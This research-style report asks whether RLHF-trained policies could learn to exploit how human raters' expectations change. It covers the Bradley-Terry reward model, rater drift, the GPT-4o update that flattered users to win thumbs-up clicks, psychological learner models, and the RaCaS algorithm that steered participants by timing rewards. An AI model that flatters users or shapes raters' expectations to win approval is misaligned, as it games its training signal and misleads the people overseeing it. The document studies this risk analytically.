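# Whether policies trained on human feedback learn to exploit how raters learn

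## Human feedback training and what it would mean to exploit a rater's learning

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce outputs that people, or a model of people's judgments, rate highly. Chatbot developers use it because most people can say which of two answers is better, even though nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. The people who supply these judgments are called raters, and they include both paid annotators and ordinary users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. The model being trained is called the policy, a rule that takes a prompt and chooses an output.

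A rater who has judged four hundred answers this week probably expects something different from the next one than they did at the start. Most accounts of RLHF leave out such changes and describe the rater as noisy and perhaps biased, but constant over time. Whether a policy can learn to exploit these changes is a narrower question than whether RLHF has flaws, and answering it requires a fairly exact account of how ratings shape the policy's behavior.

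### From a rating to a trained model

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus. The pretrained model is good at continuing documents but unreliable at answering questions. Developers then fine-tune it on prompts paired with good responses. RLHF starts from this fine-tuned model and has three steps.

First, a rater compares two responses sampled from the model for the same prompt and picks one. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how companies buy these preference labels. A company agrees on long written instructions with a data vendor, which then delivers labels in weekly batches, typically over about six weeks. The company expects to throw out a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones.

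Second, developers fit a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number, r. The link between scores and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored response a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. To fit the model, developers take each labeled pair, compute the probability that the current scores assign to the rater's choice, and adjust the network's parameters to raise it. The adjustment is large when that probability was low and tiny when it was already high. After training on enough pairs, the network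 can score responses that no rater has seen, and developers usually freeze its parameters.

Third, the policy trains against the frozen reward model. It writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Left alone, this would push the policy toward strange text far from anything the raters compared, where the scores mean little. So developers subtract a penalty for straying from the starting model. The quantity to maximize, averaged over the policy's own responses y to prompts x, is

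r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives response y, π₀(y|x) is the probability under the starting model, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from that model. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

The exact solution to this objective is a policy that multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Training can therefore amplify a slight preference among raters. Suppose raters pick the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the longer answer's score is about 0.2 higher. If the starting model gave the two answers equally often and β is 0.1, the fully trained policy gives the longer one about 88% of the time.

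No person takes part in the third step. The policy is trained against a model of what raters preferred some weeks earlier, so it could affect a rater only through the next round of labeling, if there is one. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes offline RLHF, which uses only comparisons collected before the policy starts to change, from online RLHF, in which developers gather new comparisons during training. Commercial practice has often been closer to the online case. Lambert reports that labels work best on outputs from the current family of models, and that Meta collected data for its Llama 2 model in 14 stages. Repeated rounds create a loop in which the policy's outputs become the raters' experience, and the raters' next labels train the next reward model.

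### The assumption of a stable rater

The Bradley-Terry formula has no term for time or for what the rater saw before. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make this explicit. The usual method assumes that for any prompt there is one fixed probability of preferring one response to another, and that disagreement among labels is noise around it. They write down an alternative in which the score depends on the rater's state s at that moment:

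P(rater in state s prefers A to B) = σ(r(A | s) − r(B | s))

The reward model never observes the rater's state s, so it fits an average over whatever states the raters were in. More data averages out their effect if the states scatter evenly around a stable preference, but a long-lasting bias in one direction remains in the learned reward.

Their paper proposes a hypothesis and a way to audit for it, but contains no measurements of its own. The states it covers are mostly strain and distress from working conditions, which a policy need not have caused. Its inventory of what preference datasets record is still useful. These datasets hold the prompt, the responses and the choice, often a timestamp, and sometimes an identifier for the rater. They seldom record what the rater had already seen, how long they had been working or when they took a break. An ordinary dataset therefore usually lacks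 the columns needed to check for the effects of experience.

### Comparisons, ratings and thumbs

The most common label is a pairwise comparison, though raters often use a finer scale. Lambert gives a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that doesn't allow ties. Training usually discards the strength of the preference and keeps only which response the rater preferred.

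A numerical rating scores one response on its own, for example from 1 to 5. Developers can turn ratings into comparisons by pairing a prompt's highest-rated response with a lower-rated one. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are cruder, since they record only one bit about one response, and only from users who choose to click.

These formats differ in how vulnerable they are to changes in the rater. A rating depends on the rater's internal standard, so if that standard rises, every score falls. Comparisons are less vulnerable. If a bad mood lowers the scores of both responses equally, the subtraction in the Bradley-Terry formula cancels the effect. But a change in what the rater cares about doesn't cancel. A person who has tired of long answers after reading a hundred of them will now favor the shorter of two, and the label will reflect that new preference. Thumbs look the most vulnerable,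 since there is no second response to compare with and the user may have been talking to versions of the same model for months, which would have shaped much of what they expect from a chatbot.

### How much human ratings still count

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls RLHF the dominant technique for aligning language models with human goals, and *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that most providers depend heavily on it but disclose little about how they use it.

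People who build training pipelines give a more mixed picture. In *Lecture 7* of a 2026 course on the subject, Lambert recounts how feedback from AI judges went from a disputed substitute for human feedback to the default. An early example is Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a language model compares two responses against written principles and its choices replace the raters' labels. Much of the shift is due to price. Lambert estimates that one human preference label costs $1 to $10 or more, while an AI label costs less than a cent. For mathematics and code, developers often need neither, because a program can check the answer. In a November 2026 talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert dates this change to early 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 model made large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning problems central to training. When answers are hard to check,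 current systems rely heavily on language models as graders, according to the same talk.

The talk also cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that training after pretraining rose from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% by the end of 2026. We can't infer much about raters from this, since a human label uses almost no computing but can still strongly affect how a model behaves.

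AI developers still collect human preference labels. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two of its 2026 models, Anthropic states that it engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection", among other tasks. Lambert reports that leading laboratories treat human preference data as a competitive advantage worth guarding, and that no study has mapped the best balance between human and AI labels across domains. The balance used for the newest models is not public. Some labels credited to humans may also come from AI. *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026) relays an investigation by the news site 404 Media, which found that OpenAI has thousands of contractors working to improve its models and that several had lost the job for having an AI do the work.

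Human ratings are probably now a small part of the training signal by volume, and matter most for tone, helpfulness and other qualities that no program can check. This narrows the question about learning, because an AI judge with frozen weights that reads each pair afresh can't grow used to anything. At most, it could inherit a standard from human raters whose standards had already shifted. Lambert mentions other weaknesses of AI judges, including inconsistency and a preference for their own writing.

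### Weaknesses that stay put and standards that move

A fixed weakness is an error a person makes regardless of what came before. For example, suppose a waiter notices that diners tip more when he praises their choice of dish, so he praises everyone. This works on a diner's first visit, and it would work equally well if the day's diners had come in a different order.

An estate agent with one ordinary house to sell first shows the buyers two damp, overpriced ones. By the third viewing, they expect less for their money, so the ordinary house looks like a good deal. The trick would have failed if she had shown that house first. She is exploiting the buyers' learning dynamics, the way a person's expectations or standards change from one trial to the next in response to what happened.

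A simple test, in principle, is to shuffle the outputs or show each one to a new rater. This removes any advantage that came from the order in which a rater saw them, so any advantage that remains comes from a fixed weakness in raters' judgment.

Fixed weaknesses in RLHF are easy to find. Lambert lists raters' taste for long answers, certain formatting, strong opening lines and flattery. The best-known case in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released in late April 2025 and began to withdraw within days. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals with different weights, and that this update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI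 believes that this and other changes combined to weaken the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the company released it because users in a trial liked it.

*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's first statement, which said that the company had given too much weight to users' immediate reactions and had not allowed enough for how people's interactions with the chatbot change over time. This describes users changing in a way that the training signal missed. Neither account suggests that the model gained approval by changing them. A compliment can earn a thumbs-up in the first minute of the first conversation, before the user has had time to change.

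Exploiting a fixed weakness in a rater can also change the rater's standards. A user who gets praise every day may come to expect it and then mark down a plain answer as cold. Raters can also change for reasons unrelated to the policy, as when a tired rater prefers short answers late in a shift. A policy that learns to be brief from that rater's labels has benefited from the change but did not cause it, because the rater would have tired whatever the policy wrote.

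### What exploiting a rater's learning requires

For a policy to do what the estate agent does, four things have to be true at once.

1. **Raters change with experience.** If the five-hundredth judgment follows the same rule as the first, there is nothing to exploit beyond fixed weaknesses.

2. **The change is predictable.** Standards that wander at random only add noise. The policy doesn't need anything like a theory of the rater, but there has to be some regularity between what a rater has seen and what they will reward next, and training has to be able to pick it up.

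3. **The policy's outputs can steer the change.** Pay, fatigue and new instructions from the vendor also move raters, and the policy controls none of these. Its grip is weaker still if each rater sees a shuffled mixture of outputs from many models.

4. **Training pays the policy for steering.** The agent can afford to waste two viewings because her commission comes from the third. Standard RLHF scores each response separately. A policy that trained that way on house viewings would get two bad scores for the damp houses and no credit for the effect they had on the sale, and it would learn to stop showing them.

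The fourth condition looks hardest to meet in the standard pipeline. It depends on the horizon, which is the number of future steps whose reward counts when the policy is trained. A long enough horizon can create an influence incentive, meaning that the best policy includes changing the person.

Each line of evidence bears on some of these conditions. Psychologists' models of trial-by-trial learning are relevant to the first two, as are studies of rater drift, the gradual change in the standard a rater applies to the same kind of item. Experiments in which an algorithm chooses what a person sees next test the second and third together, mostly in simple laboratory games. Mathematical analyses of training objectives bear on the fourth, as do experiments that train language models on the approval of users, who are often simulated.

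## Mathematical models of how people learn from one trial to the next

If experience changes people in a regular way, an equation should predict someone's next choice from their earlier choices and the results. Psychologists have fitted such equations for decades, mostly to the choices of people playing simple gambling games. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) describes a game in which a player chooses a thousand times between two slot machines. One pays out on 20% of plays and the other on 80%, and the player has to learn which is which. Psychologists call these equations reinforcement learning models, with the person as the learner.

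### The update rule and the choice rule

The basic equation describes how an expectation changes after one outcome:

V becomes V + α(r − V)

V is the payout a player expects from a slot machine, and r is the outcome, 1 for a payout and 0 for nothing. The difference r − V is the prediction error. After each play, V changes by a fraction α of that error, where α is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. A player who expects 0.5, wins, and has a learning rate of 0.3 will expect 0.65 next time. Each update keeps a share 1 − α of the previous expectation, so older outcomes count for less. At α = 0.3, the latest outcome has a weight of 0.3, and the outcome five plays earlier has a weight of about 0.05.

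A second equation, the softmax rule, turns expectations into choices. With two machines it is

P(choose A) = σ(θ(V_A − V_B))

Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula, with expectations in place of scores. The parameter θ measures how strongly expectations influence choice. At θ = 0 the player chooses at random, and at very large θ almost always takes the machine with the higher V. V changes after every play, which is the important difference from the reward model in RLHF.

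Researchers fit α and θ to a person by testing different values against that person's record. Suppose both machines start at 0.5, θ is 5, and the player tries machine A and wins. The rules give a 68% chance that the player picks A again if α is 0.3, and a 56% chance if α is 0.1. Picking A again is therefore weak evidence for the higher learning rate. A computer multiplies the probabilities of the player's choices over the whole record and searches for the values of α and θ that make the product largest. Extra parameters always improve the fit somewhat, so researchers who compare rival equations subtract a penalty for each parameter.

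The result is a learner model, which takes a person's history and returns a probability for their next choice. Researchers have since used learner models to steer people's choices as well as predict them.

### Learning more from good news than from bad

The basic rule gives wins and losses the same learning rate. *Behavioural and neural characterization of optimistic reinforcement learning* (Lefebvre, Lebreton and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people also learn at the same rate from both. Fifty people chose between pairs of abstract symbols in a brain scanner. Each symbol paid €0.50 either 25% or 75% of the time, and nothing otherwise. In a second experiment, 35 people made choices outside the scanner, and each outcome was a win or a loss of €0.50.

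An equation with two learning rates fitted the data better than the basic rule, even after the penalty for the extra parameter. In the first experiment, the average rate was 0.36 for outcomes better than expected (α+) and 0.22 for outcomes worse than expected (α−). In the second, the rates were 0.45 and 0.18.

These averages combine people who learned differently. In the first experiment, a single learning rate described 25 of the 50 people better than two separate rates did. The other 25 had average rates of 0.27 for outcomes that were better than expected and 0.04 for disappointments, so they hardly reacted to disappointments. When both symbols in a pair paid only 25% of the time, these people settled more firmly on one of them, although neither was better.

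Palminteri and colleagues (2017), in *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, also showed people what the option they had turned down would have paid. The pattern reversed for that option, and people learned more from bad news than from good news. Both patterns favor the choice already made, so these psychologists call this confirmation bias. Chambon, Théro and colleagues (2020), in *Information about action outcomes differentially affects learning from self-determined versus imposed choices*, found the bias when people chose freely but not when the experimenters dictated the choice.

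In a review of this work, *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning* (2022), Palminteri and Lebreton argue that the asymmetry generally appears across tasks and species, and that it leads to over-optimistic expectations. *The shadowing effect of initial expectation on learning asymmetry* reports no consensus in the literature on the asymmetry's direction, and points to the starting expectation that researchers assume when they fit the model as one reason. Someone who began the game hopeful will seem to overreact to losses if the model assumes that they began with no hopes.

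### What two learning rates do to an expectation

Take a person with α+ = 0.3 and α− = 0.1, and a source of answers that is right a fraction p of the time. A right answer raises the expectation by 0.3 × (1 − V), and a wrong one lowers it by 0.1 × V. On average the expectation stops moving when the two balance, that is, when pα+(1 − V) = (1 − p)α−V. Solving for V gives

V* = pα+ / (pα+ + (1 − p)α−)

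For a source that is right half the time, V* is 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75, so this person will keep expecting the source to be right three times in four, however long they use it. If the learning rates were equal, V* would equal p.

The order of outcomes also affects the person's expectation, V. If V starts at 0.5, two right answers followed by two wrong ones move it to 0.65, 0.755, 0.68 and finally 0.61. Two wrong answers followed by two right ones move it to 0.45, 0.405, 0.58 and finally 0.71. The final expectation is 0.10 higher when the right answers come last.

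Order matters under the basic rule too, even without the asymmetry. With both learning rates at 0.2, the two sequences end at 0.44 and 0.56, a slightly wider gap than with unequal rates. The order matters because the influence of old outcomes fades, while the asymmetry raises the overall level.

Fading also limits what anyone could gain by arranging the order of right and wrong answers. Each later right answer shrinks the gap between the two histories to 0.7 of its size, and each later wrong answer shrinks it to 0.9. After ten more answers, half of them right, a tenth of the gap is left. Under this equation, anyone trying to benefit from the order would have to arrange it shortly before the judgment that mattered.

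### A habit of repeating choices can look the same

Kentaro Katahira raised a serious objection to the asymmetry in 2018. Many people tend to repeat their choices whatever the outcome, so a player with this habit often stays with a machine after a loss as well as after a win. If the equation has no term for habit, it can fit the repeated choices after losses only with a small α−, the learning rate for losses. The fitted model then shows a learning asymmetry even if the player learns equally from wins and losses.

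The remedy is to add a running record of how often the person has recently chosen each option, and let it influence the next choice alongside V. Sugawara and Katahira did this in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning* (2021), using data from an online experiment with 143 people in each of two versions. Adding the record removed an asymmetry that had been clear without it. The asymmetry remained when the record covered only the latest choice, so the habit of repeating choices seems to build up over several plays. The asymmetry also held up in one of two older datasets that other researchers had published as evidence for it.

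Palminteri replied with a larger reanalysis, *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2023), which covered nine experiments, 363 people and 126,192 choices. Adding the habit term shrank the confirmation bias but did not remove it.

The combined equation can still produce a false asymmetry. In *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2025) simulated players who repeated choices out of habit but learned equally from wins and losses. When they fitted the combined equation to these players' choices, the results showed an asymmetry in nearly every experimental design. In one common design, the false asymmetry disappeared only after about 7,000 choices per person, whereas the experiments under discussion typically collected 200 to 400.

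They therefore tested whether the asymmetry in real data was larger than the false one that habit alone would produce. It was in five of ten published experiments, or in four if they measured the asymmetry relative to the overall speed of learning. The pooled result from all ten was clearly positive, with a gap of around 0.1 between the two rates. So the asymmetry is probably real, but it is about half the size of the one in the worked example and too small for most single experiments to establish.

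Godara (2025), in *Bias or Optimality?*, offers a different explanation, in which the player has no bias. A careful statistician estimating a fixed payout rate gives each new result less weight as evidence accumulates, so the fifth play can change the estimate much more than the four-hundred-and-first. A player who learns this way also switches less and less. Godara shows that researchers who fit the usual equation with constant learning rates to this behavior find the same biases.

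Different models of learning can predict similar choices in an ordinary game but imply different ways to steer someone. If people learn as a statistician would, two right answers and two wrong ones lead to the same estimate in any order. But if they choose out of habit, the first few choices matter most, because later ones tend to copy them. A model that assumes the wrong mechanism might predict well on ordinary sequences and fail on the unusual ones that someone trying to steer a person would produce.

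### Repeating what paid and working out why it paid

In a slot-machine game, a player who only repeats rewarded choices behaves much like one who understands why they were rewarded. In 2011, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues published what is now called the two-step task, which distinguishes these players. In a popular version, the player first picks one of two spaceships. Ship A flies to the red planet on 70% of trips and to the purple planet on the rest, and ship B does the reverse. On either planet, the player then picks one of two aliens, who may or may not give treasure. Each alien's chance of giving treasure drifts slowly, so the player has to keep learning.

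Suppose ship A makes one of its rare trips to the purple planet, and an alien there hands over treasure. A model-free learner repeats what was rewarded and takes ship A again. A model-based learner reasons from knowledge of how the ships fly and switches to ship B, the better way to get back to purple. After usual trips the two agree, so the rare trips separate them:

| Last trip | Treasure | Model-free learner tends to | Model-based learner tends to |
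| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual | Yes | Keep the ship | Keep the ship |
| Usual | No | Switch | Switch |
| Rare | Yes | Keep the ship | Switch |
| Rare | No | Switch | Keep the ship |

Daw and colleagues found signs of both patterns and concluded that people mix the two kinds of learning. For years, other researchers used each person's mixture to measure how much that person relied on habit.

Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare challenged this reading in 2020. They showed that simulated players who reasoned at every step but misunderstood the game produced the same mixed pattern. They also found that many real participants had misunderstood it. When they gave people fuller instructions, including a story about magic carpets that explained the rare trips, choices became almost entirely model-based. Much of the apparent habit may have been reasoning based on a misunderstanding of the task.

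### Equations and networks that learn the rule from data

In all this work, researchers wrote down the equation first and then fitted it. LaFollette, Yuval and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven equation discovery reveals nonlinear reinforcement learning in humans*, used an algorithm to search for the equation instead. Their participants inspected 100 phones from a factory, one at a time, and after each one stated the chance that the next would work. These statements measured expectations directly, so the researchers did not have to infer them from choices. The algorithm searched a list of possible terms, including those in the basic rule, for a short combination that fitted the data.

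With 455 people it found that the change in the expectation Q after each phone was about

0.11r − 0.24Q²

A second study, with 177 people and a less steady factory, produced an equation of the same form, with coefficients of 0.10 and 0.17. (LaFollette and colleagues print the left-hand side as the next value of Q, but the rest of their analysis works only if it is the change in Q.) The squared term makes high expectations hard to sustain. In the first study the ceiling is √(0.11/0.24), or about 0.68, and people whose expectations were above it tended to lower them even after a working phone.

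For a source that is right half the time, the discovered equation settles near 0.48, far below the 0.75 in the worked example with two learning rates. LaFollette and colleagues put their equation into the models from nine published datasets and got a better fit in eight, including both of Lefebvre's experiments. In one two-step dataset, the equation also changed the conclusion. Higher stakes made no difference to how model-based people were in the original analysis, but made them less model-based in the new one.

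The equation describes any one person imperfectly. It accounted for only about 20% of the variation in how expectations changed, compared with 14% and 17% for the basic rule in the two studies. When LaFollette and colleagues fitted it to individuals, the coefficients varied widely, and some other rule fit about a third of the participants better.

Small recurrent neural networks can model learning without researchers choosing the terms of an equation in advance. Such a network carries a few numbers from one trial to the next and learns from the data how each outcome should change them. With one to four of these numbers, it can predict individual choices in several reward-learning tasks better than the standard equations do. Because there are so few, researchers can plot how an outcome changes each one and read the learning rule from the graph. For example, a graph can show that a person's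 learning rate depends on how strongly they already prefer an option.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) built Centaur by further training Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. This training targeted only the model's predictions of the human responses. When tested on people whose data had been held back, Centaur gave the choice a person actually made a typical probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for models that psychologists had built for the particular tasks. These probabilities are converted from the paper's scores. Centaur also beat the specialist model on the magic-carpet version of the two-step task, which was not in its training data.

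That test is easier than it may sound because Centaur reads the person's real choices up to that point before each prediction. Planning a sequence of outcomes would require Centaur to simulate later choices using its own earlier simulated choices as history, and small errors could then build up. Binz and colleagues tried this on three tasks and found realistic behavior, including the full range from model-free to model-based players. In a 2025 critique, *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Sabrina Namazova and colleagues accepted that Centaur predicts well but found that the behavior it generates departs systematically from human data.

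These newer models matter for the question of exploitation mainly because they don't need a theory of the person in advance, which a policy in training wouldn't have either. They show that a general learning system can find regularities in how people respond to outcomes, provided it gets long records of what each person saw, chose and received.

### What plays the part of reward for a rater

In all the slot-machine games, the computer shows a payout after each choice, but a paid rater who prefers answer A to answer B usually just sees the next pair. The update rule needs a value for the reward r, and it isn't obvious what that value would be for a rater.

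Money is one candidate for the outcome that raters learn from. A data vendor can mix in pairs whose right answer it has already decided, then pay a bonus to raters who match it or drop those who don't. Raters would learn the vendor's standard from this, but the policy has no control over the payout. The signal may also arrive late. If a rater hears once a week that their work was good, the equation has to spread one outcome over several hundred choices.

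For an ordinary user, the answer itself can be the reward, depending on whether the code runs or the explanation clears something up. In these cases the policy does supply r, often within seconds, so people who click thumbs-up buttons resemble the players in these experiments more closely than paid annotators do.

Even then, the equations describe users' expectations, not their ratings, and the two could be linked in at least two ways. Users might give a thumbs-up when an answer comes from a source they have learned to expect good things from, in which case a policy would gain by raising that expectation, V. Or they might reward pleasant surprise, r − V, and the policy would gain by keeping V low. With the learning rates from the worked example, a right answer gives a prediction error of about 0.60 after two wrong answers and about 0.25 after two right ones. The policy's best strategy therefore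 depends on which link holds, and gambling experiments can't settle that because their participants don't rate anything.

Many raters can't tell whether an answer was good even after judging it. *Ambiguity and confirmation bias in reward learning* proposes that people fill in unclear outcomes from what they already believe. A rater who thinks confident answers tend to be correct could count each one as a success and grow surer of that belief without ever checking it. But people may also change very little when they get no feedback. In the *Rooted in Choice* experiment, the effect of feedback during a single session soon faded, while the personal biases people showed without feedback were still there months later. If the same is true of paid raters, their biases would be more like fixed weaknesses than effects of learning.

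Researchers could fit learner models to raters directly, but preference datasets, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk noted, seldom record the history that this would take.

The two-step task suggests that some raters would be harder to steer than others. A model-free rater who gets three good answers in a row from a chatbot will expect a fourth. A model-based rater may notice that the three questions were easy and discount the good answers, much as the player discounts ship A's lucky trip. To mislead the model-based rater, a policy would have to affect the rater's beliefs about what produces good answers, as well as time its good answers well.

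Such beliefs can be wrong, as they were for Feher da Silva and Hare's participants. A rater who believes that answers with citations come from careful research is using a model, and a policy can exploit that model by adding citations. Model-based raters might therefore resist crude manipulation through rewards but still be swayed by misleading evidence. An experimenter could test this by measuring how model-based people are, letting an algorithm try to steer them, and seeing whether the more model-based ones resist.

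## The Choice Engineering Competition

A designer who can predict someone's next choice may also be able to change it. Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, announced a contest to test how well this works. Research teams tried to make participants prefer one of two options that gave rewards equally often, and the organizers tested the entries on 3,521 people.

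### A hundred choices and fifty rewards

Each participant chose between two options 100 times, trying to collect as many rewards as possible. After each choice, they learned whether it had earned a reward, but not whether the other option would have. The organizers recruited them through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online labor market, and paid them $0.40 plus one cent per reward.

Participants did not know that a designer was trying to steer them toward one of the options, the target. The designer had to put a reward on each option in exactly 25 of the 100 trials, and could choose only which trials those were. A trial could have a reward on one option, both or neither.

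Without the 25-reward rule, the problem would be trivial because a designer could put every reward on the target. Dan and Loewenstein compare the constrained version to planning a seminar with a different guest lecturer each week. The organizer knows which lectures are more interesting but can only choose their order to keep attendance high all year.

The rule also includes the shuffling test for exploiting learning dynamics. If the 25 rewards on each side fell at random, people would choose the target about half the time. A preference reliably above 50% must come from the timing of the rewards, which matters only because earlier outcomes affect later choices.

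The contest had two tracks. In the static track, the designer fixed the whole schedule in advance, choosing from about 6 × 10⁴⁶ schedules that satisfied the rule. In the dynamic track, the designer submitted a program that used the participant's choices and the rewards so far to allocate the rewards for each trial. The program had to do this before the participant clicked, so it could place a reward where the participant would miss it only by predicting their choice.

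### Rules of thumb against fitted models

The economist Richard Thaler coined the term "choice architecture" for influencing people's choices with insights from behavioral economics. Dan and Loewenstein asked whether "choice engineering", which uses a quantitative model of the person, would work better. An architect might rely on the primacy effect, the outsized influence of first impressions, and put the target option's rewards at the beginning and the other option's at the end. An engineer would use a model to simulate people and search for the reward schedule that best steers them toward the target.

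Dan and Loewenstein's own demonstration used only simulated players, who followed Q-learning, a standard model built on the basic update rule. The architect's schedule, a rule of thumb, got these players to choose the target 55% of the time. A static schedule optimized for Q-learning reached 64%, and a neural network trained to allocate rewards dynamically reached 70%. But when Dan and Loewenstein optimized the schedules for a different model of choice, called CATIE, the Q-learning players chose the target only 53% of the time with the static schedule and 52% with the dynamic one, less often than with the architect's schedule.

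### Fixed schedules and real people

The Choice Engineering Competition was open to anyone. As results came in, the organizers assigned more participants to the schedules that were doing well, to tell the best ones apart.

Haran Shani-Narkiss and Oren Amsalem, then doctoral students in computational neuroscience, entered both tracks. Their account, *Behind RaCaS*, explains how they designed their static schedules. They clustered the target's rewards early to make a good first impression. They delayed many of the other side's rewards until the end, when participants might have given up on it. They tried to hide others on trials when people were unlikely to choose that side, such as the trial after a reward on the target, because they assumed that people rarely switch just after a reward. Their best schedule led people to choose the target about 64% of the time.

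The basic update rule can explain why an early lead lasts. A person's expectation of an option changes only when they try it, so a low expectation persists once they stop. Suppose a participant with a learning rate of 0.3 starts out expecting 0.5 from each side. Two unrewarded tries on the non-target side lower that expectation to about 0.25, where it stays until the participant tries that side again. The designer can then put rewards there with little risk of the participant finding them.

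The best static schedule was based on CATIE, a model whose name stands for contingent average, trend, inertia and exploration. Technion UK's *Beyond intuition* (2025), a statement on the organizers' results, reports that this schedule significantly outperformed those based on Q-learning or on intuition alone. A contingent average is the average payoff on past occasions that followed the same recent outcomes, so CATIE can pick up sequences that Q-learning misses. One reason to use a richer model is that a good outcome can briefly make people less likely to choose the best option, as *Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect* reports.

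In the 2019 simulations, schedules built for CATIE had little effect on the Q-learning players. With real people, they beat schedules built for Q-learning, which suggests that people resemble CATIE more closely. But the model's advantage over the best intuitive schedule was small. *Behind RaCaS* reports no significant difference between the static winner and Shani-Narkiss and Amsalem's entry, which scored 64%. The static winner scored about 65%, judging by the reported gaps between it and the dynamic entries.

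### How RaCaS steers a participant

When Shani-Narkiss and Amsalem tested their static schedules on colleagues, people kept saying things like "I think I've figured out the logic." The designers began to suspect that the feeling of understanding a pattern could hold people's attention even when it earned them nothing extra. They built their dynamic entry, RaCaS (Regularity as Carrot and Stick), around this idea. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes how it works.

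RaCaS begins by paying out on every second click on the target and never on the other side. A participant who keeps choosing the target soon sees the alternation. The program then stretches the interval, which gives the participant a new pattern to work out, and shortens it again near the end:

| Trials | A participant who stays on the target gets a reward on |
| --- | --- |
| 1–11 | Every second click |
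| 12–25 | Every third click |
| 26–40 | Every fourth click |
| 41–60 | Every fifth click |
| 61–80 | Every fourth click |
| 81–100 | Every third click |

If the participant tries the other side, the program suspends the pattern and resumes it only after the participant has returned to the target and shown some commitment to it. After ten unrewarded clicks in a row, the program switches to an easier version to draw the participant back.

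RaCaS also has to place 25 rewards on the other side without letting the participant find many of them. It places some on trials when the target also has a reward. A participant who has spotted the pattern will almost certainly click the target on those trials, to collect the reward and confirm the guess. RaCaS places the remaining rewards on the last trials.

The organizers tested two nearly identical versions of the entry on 262 people, who chose the target 70.4% of the time under one version and 69.2% under the other. The combined rate of 69.8% was higher than for any other entry in either track, and the preference grew through most of the session. Because the two versions produced similar results, the high rate is unlikely to be due to a lucky sample of participants.

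### Why the pattern might have worked

The basic update rule can't represent a pattern like this one. Suppose a learner with a learning rate of 0.3 keeps clicking an option that is rewarded every second time. The learner's expectation settles at about 0.59 after each reward, just before a miss, and about 0.41 after each miss, just before a reward. The learner is therefore most likely to leave just before a reward, whereas RaCaS's main hiding place depends on people doing the opposite.

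Many people seem to look for patterns, even in random sequences. In *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching*, Feher da Silva, Victorino and colleagues (2017) had 84 people repeatedly predict which of two outcomes would come next. The order was random, and one outcome came up 70% of the time. From a model fitted to the predictions, they estimated that 85% of participants searched for patterns and believed that each outcome depended on the previous one or two. RaCaS's first two patterns require no more memory than that. The last outcome is enough to predict a reward on every second click, and the last two are enough for every third. In the random game, searching for patterns lowered performance by only an estimated 6%. RaCaS may have gained more from the same habit because it supplied a pattern to find.

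People also remember more than a running estimate of each option's payout. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, recorded 862 people choosing among four options whose payouts drifted. The best conventional model predicted 60.6% of the choices of people whose data had not been used to fit it. Replacing its equations with flexible neural networks, while still storing one expected value per option, raised this only to 60.8%. A recurrent network with a richer memory predicted 68.3%, so the improvement came from storing more of the past rather than from changing the update formula.

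A liking for patterns may not explain the 69.8%, because RaCaS also gave people ordinary reasons to prefer the target. For the first 11 trials, it rewarded half the target clicks and none of the others, and any model of reward learning predicts that this would create a preference. As people tried the other side less often, the program could hide more rewards there, which made the target also look better per click and reinforced the preference. On average, about three quarters of the rewards a participant found were on the target side.

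Regular rewards also prevent long runs of misses, which may matter more than whether anyone notices the pattern. Zid, Laurie and colleagues (2026), in *Foraging models explain human exploration in uncertain tasks*, studied 258 people choosing between two decks of cards whose odds changed over time. Most stayed with a deck until its value seemed to fall below some threshold, with little regard for the other deck. Only three clearly compared the two decks' values. If RaCaS's participants behaved this way, the program mainly had to keep the target above their threshold. If an option rewards each click with 25% probability, five or more misses follow a reward about 24% of the time, whereas the RaCaS pattern never calls for more than four.

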